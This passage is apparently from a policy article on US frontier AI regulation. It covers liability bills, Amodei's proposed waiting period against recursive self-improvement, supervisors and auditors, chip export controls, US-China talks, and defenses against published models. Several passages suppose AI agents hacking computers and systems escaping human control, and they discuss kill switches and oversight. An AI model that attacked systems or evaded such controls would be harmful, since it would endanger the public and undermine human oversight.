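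Liability could reach smaller companies without any compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and achieves little against a defendant who is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

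### Amodei's five principles

The laws and the FRONTIER Act deal mainly with how carefully a company works. In his November essay, Amodei proposed rules on speed as well. Diario TI reports that they would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, not only before release. They would also report serious incidents.
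2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
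5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

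How much the wait would slow a company depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company trains a much more capable model every six months, and each one doubles the speed of its research. With a 90-day wait, the company would use the older model for the first half of that period and complete about 25% less research. A 60-day wait would reduce its research by about 16%, and Anthropic's present 14-day wait by about 4%. If new models arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would reduce it by about half. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up its own development.

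A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable." Regulators would need an agreed measure of capability, and Amodei calls OpenAI's perplexity proposal a step toward one. Regulators would also need access to internal work, because outsiders can't otherwise see which model a company's researchers are using.

Some of Amodei's critics doubt that he would accept strong rules in practice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. The company's draft law, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas the essay says federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. The essay is more recent, but supporting an actual bill would commit Anthropic to more than the essay does.

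Others in Congress want to go much further. The bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, Crowell & Moring notes. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, though a shutdown would not affect published copies of open models.

### Incumbents and the regulator

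Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that such rules would let large companies with many lawyers write the law and shut out later competitors. The thresholds partly address this objection. Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $90 million at the prices used earlier for Grok 4. A start-up below that level would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, and the most expensive federal duties would begin only after $10 billion in spending.

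Le Pogam's concern about who writes the rules is harder to answer. The FRONTIER Act directs developers to follow widely accepted industry methods, which the largest companies influence most. An agency could reduce their influence by hiring its own experts and consulting smaller developers. Exempting small developers to protect competition leaves some that build capable models outside the law. A rule based on what a model can do would cover more of them, but it would place a heavier burden on newcomers.

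He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The FRONTIER Act does limit those officials. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, prove the case at a hearing if the company asked for one, and report to Congress. The company could also appeal to a court.

These limits protect companies from a heavy-handed regulator, but the public may suffer more from one that does nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had been concerned about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor's warning would require the Secretary to consider an emergency order, but not to issue one. The bill would let state attorneys general enforce most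 of the other duties, which would help if federal officials were unwilling to act.

### Evaluators, supervisors and auditors

An evaluator who finds a serious danger can warn a company, but the company can carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor with the authority to stop it, and propose reaching that point in three stages:

1. Each company publishes who can stop its projects and how long checking takes, without waiting for its rivals.
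2. Companies sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions.
3. A law makes the arrangement permanent.

Under the contract, the companies would pay into a common fund so that no company paid its own supervisors directly. The supervisors would take a concern to a named executive, then the board, and finally an independent body, with a deadline at each step. They could block a large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of AI agents outside a secure test environment.

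Bank supervision developed similarly. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. For AI, the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and it could face the same antitrust objections as a joint pause. Supervision also becomes difficult once a developer publishes a model, because no single company then controls its use.

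Brundage and colleagues focus on giving outsiders reliable information. They describe four levels of audit and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach the second, at which auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company.

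A law today could therefore require an audit, but not one that would reliably expose a company determined to hide its research.

Auditors' independence is another problem, because the companies usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, making people wait before they move between AI companies and auditors, and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

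Audits and supervisors would work best together, since an auditor can find a problem that only a supervisor can stop. The FRONTIER Act partly combines them by giving assessors access to confidential records and letting the government decide whether to order a stop.

### Chips and data centers

A rule on computing power can apply to a developer that has made no pledge. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 21,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months, on the same assumptions as before. Few data centers can provide that many, so a government could require those that can to identify the customer and refuse to rent out the chips unless the developer has met its safety duties.

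American chip rules have a different purpose, mainly to slow China down. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. A week later, it put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Lau and colleagues report that Congress may add further controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Amodei supports it and two related bills.

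Enforcement has been inconsistent. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The Chip Security Act would help detect smuggling by requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia has also begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

Even strict controls would miss smaller projects. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, and adapting a published model takes far fewer. Export controls can make training more expensive for a foreign developer, but they do not require the developer to test its model or protect the weights.

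### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States would need China's cooperation for that. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The two governments planned another exchange by November. They have not announced any limit on training, any shared tests or any inspections.

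The incident channel could still help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for a deliberate attack. The channel would not stop either country from training the next model.

A shared limit would require each side to check the other's data centers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites in 1987, when they trusted each other very little. Inspectors could count chips and measure a site's power use. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

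### Models that anyone can already download

No rule on large companies can recall a published model. If the model can help attackers, the remaining option is to make their attacks less likely to succeed. Better defenses work against attacks that use any model, whether it came from a careful company, a foreign developer or a thief.

Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, though it does not say how serious they were. Few hospitals or local governments could do the same work without help. Proposals in Congress would pay for their training and equipment and encourage the use of AI to detect attacks and repair software.

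Finding the flaws is not enough, because attackers can exploit them before users install a fix, as GLM-5.3's results on Firefox showed. Automatic updates would shorten the delay for most people, but hospitals often have to test updates before installing them on medical equipment. Governments could help by funding faster testing and replacing equipment that no longer receives updates.

Lawmakers could also lengthen the warning by requiring developers to announce a dangerous capability, and give trusted defenders access to the model, some weeks before publishing its weights. Z.ai did this voluntarily with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. For biological threats, a few months would be enough to update the software that screens DNA orders, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.
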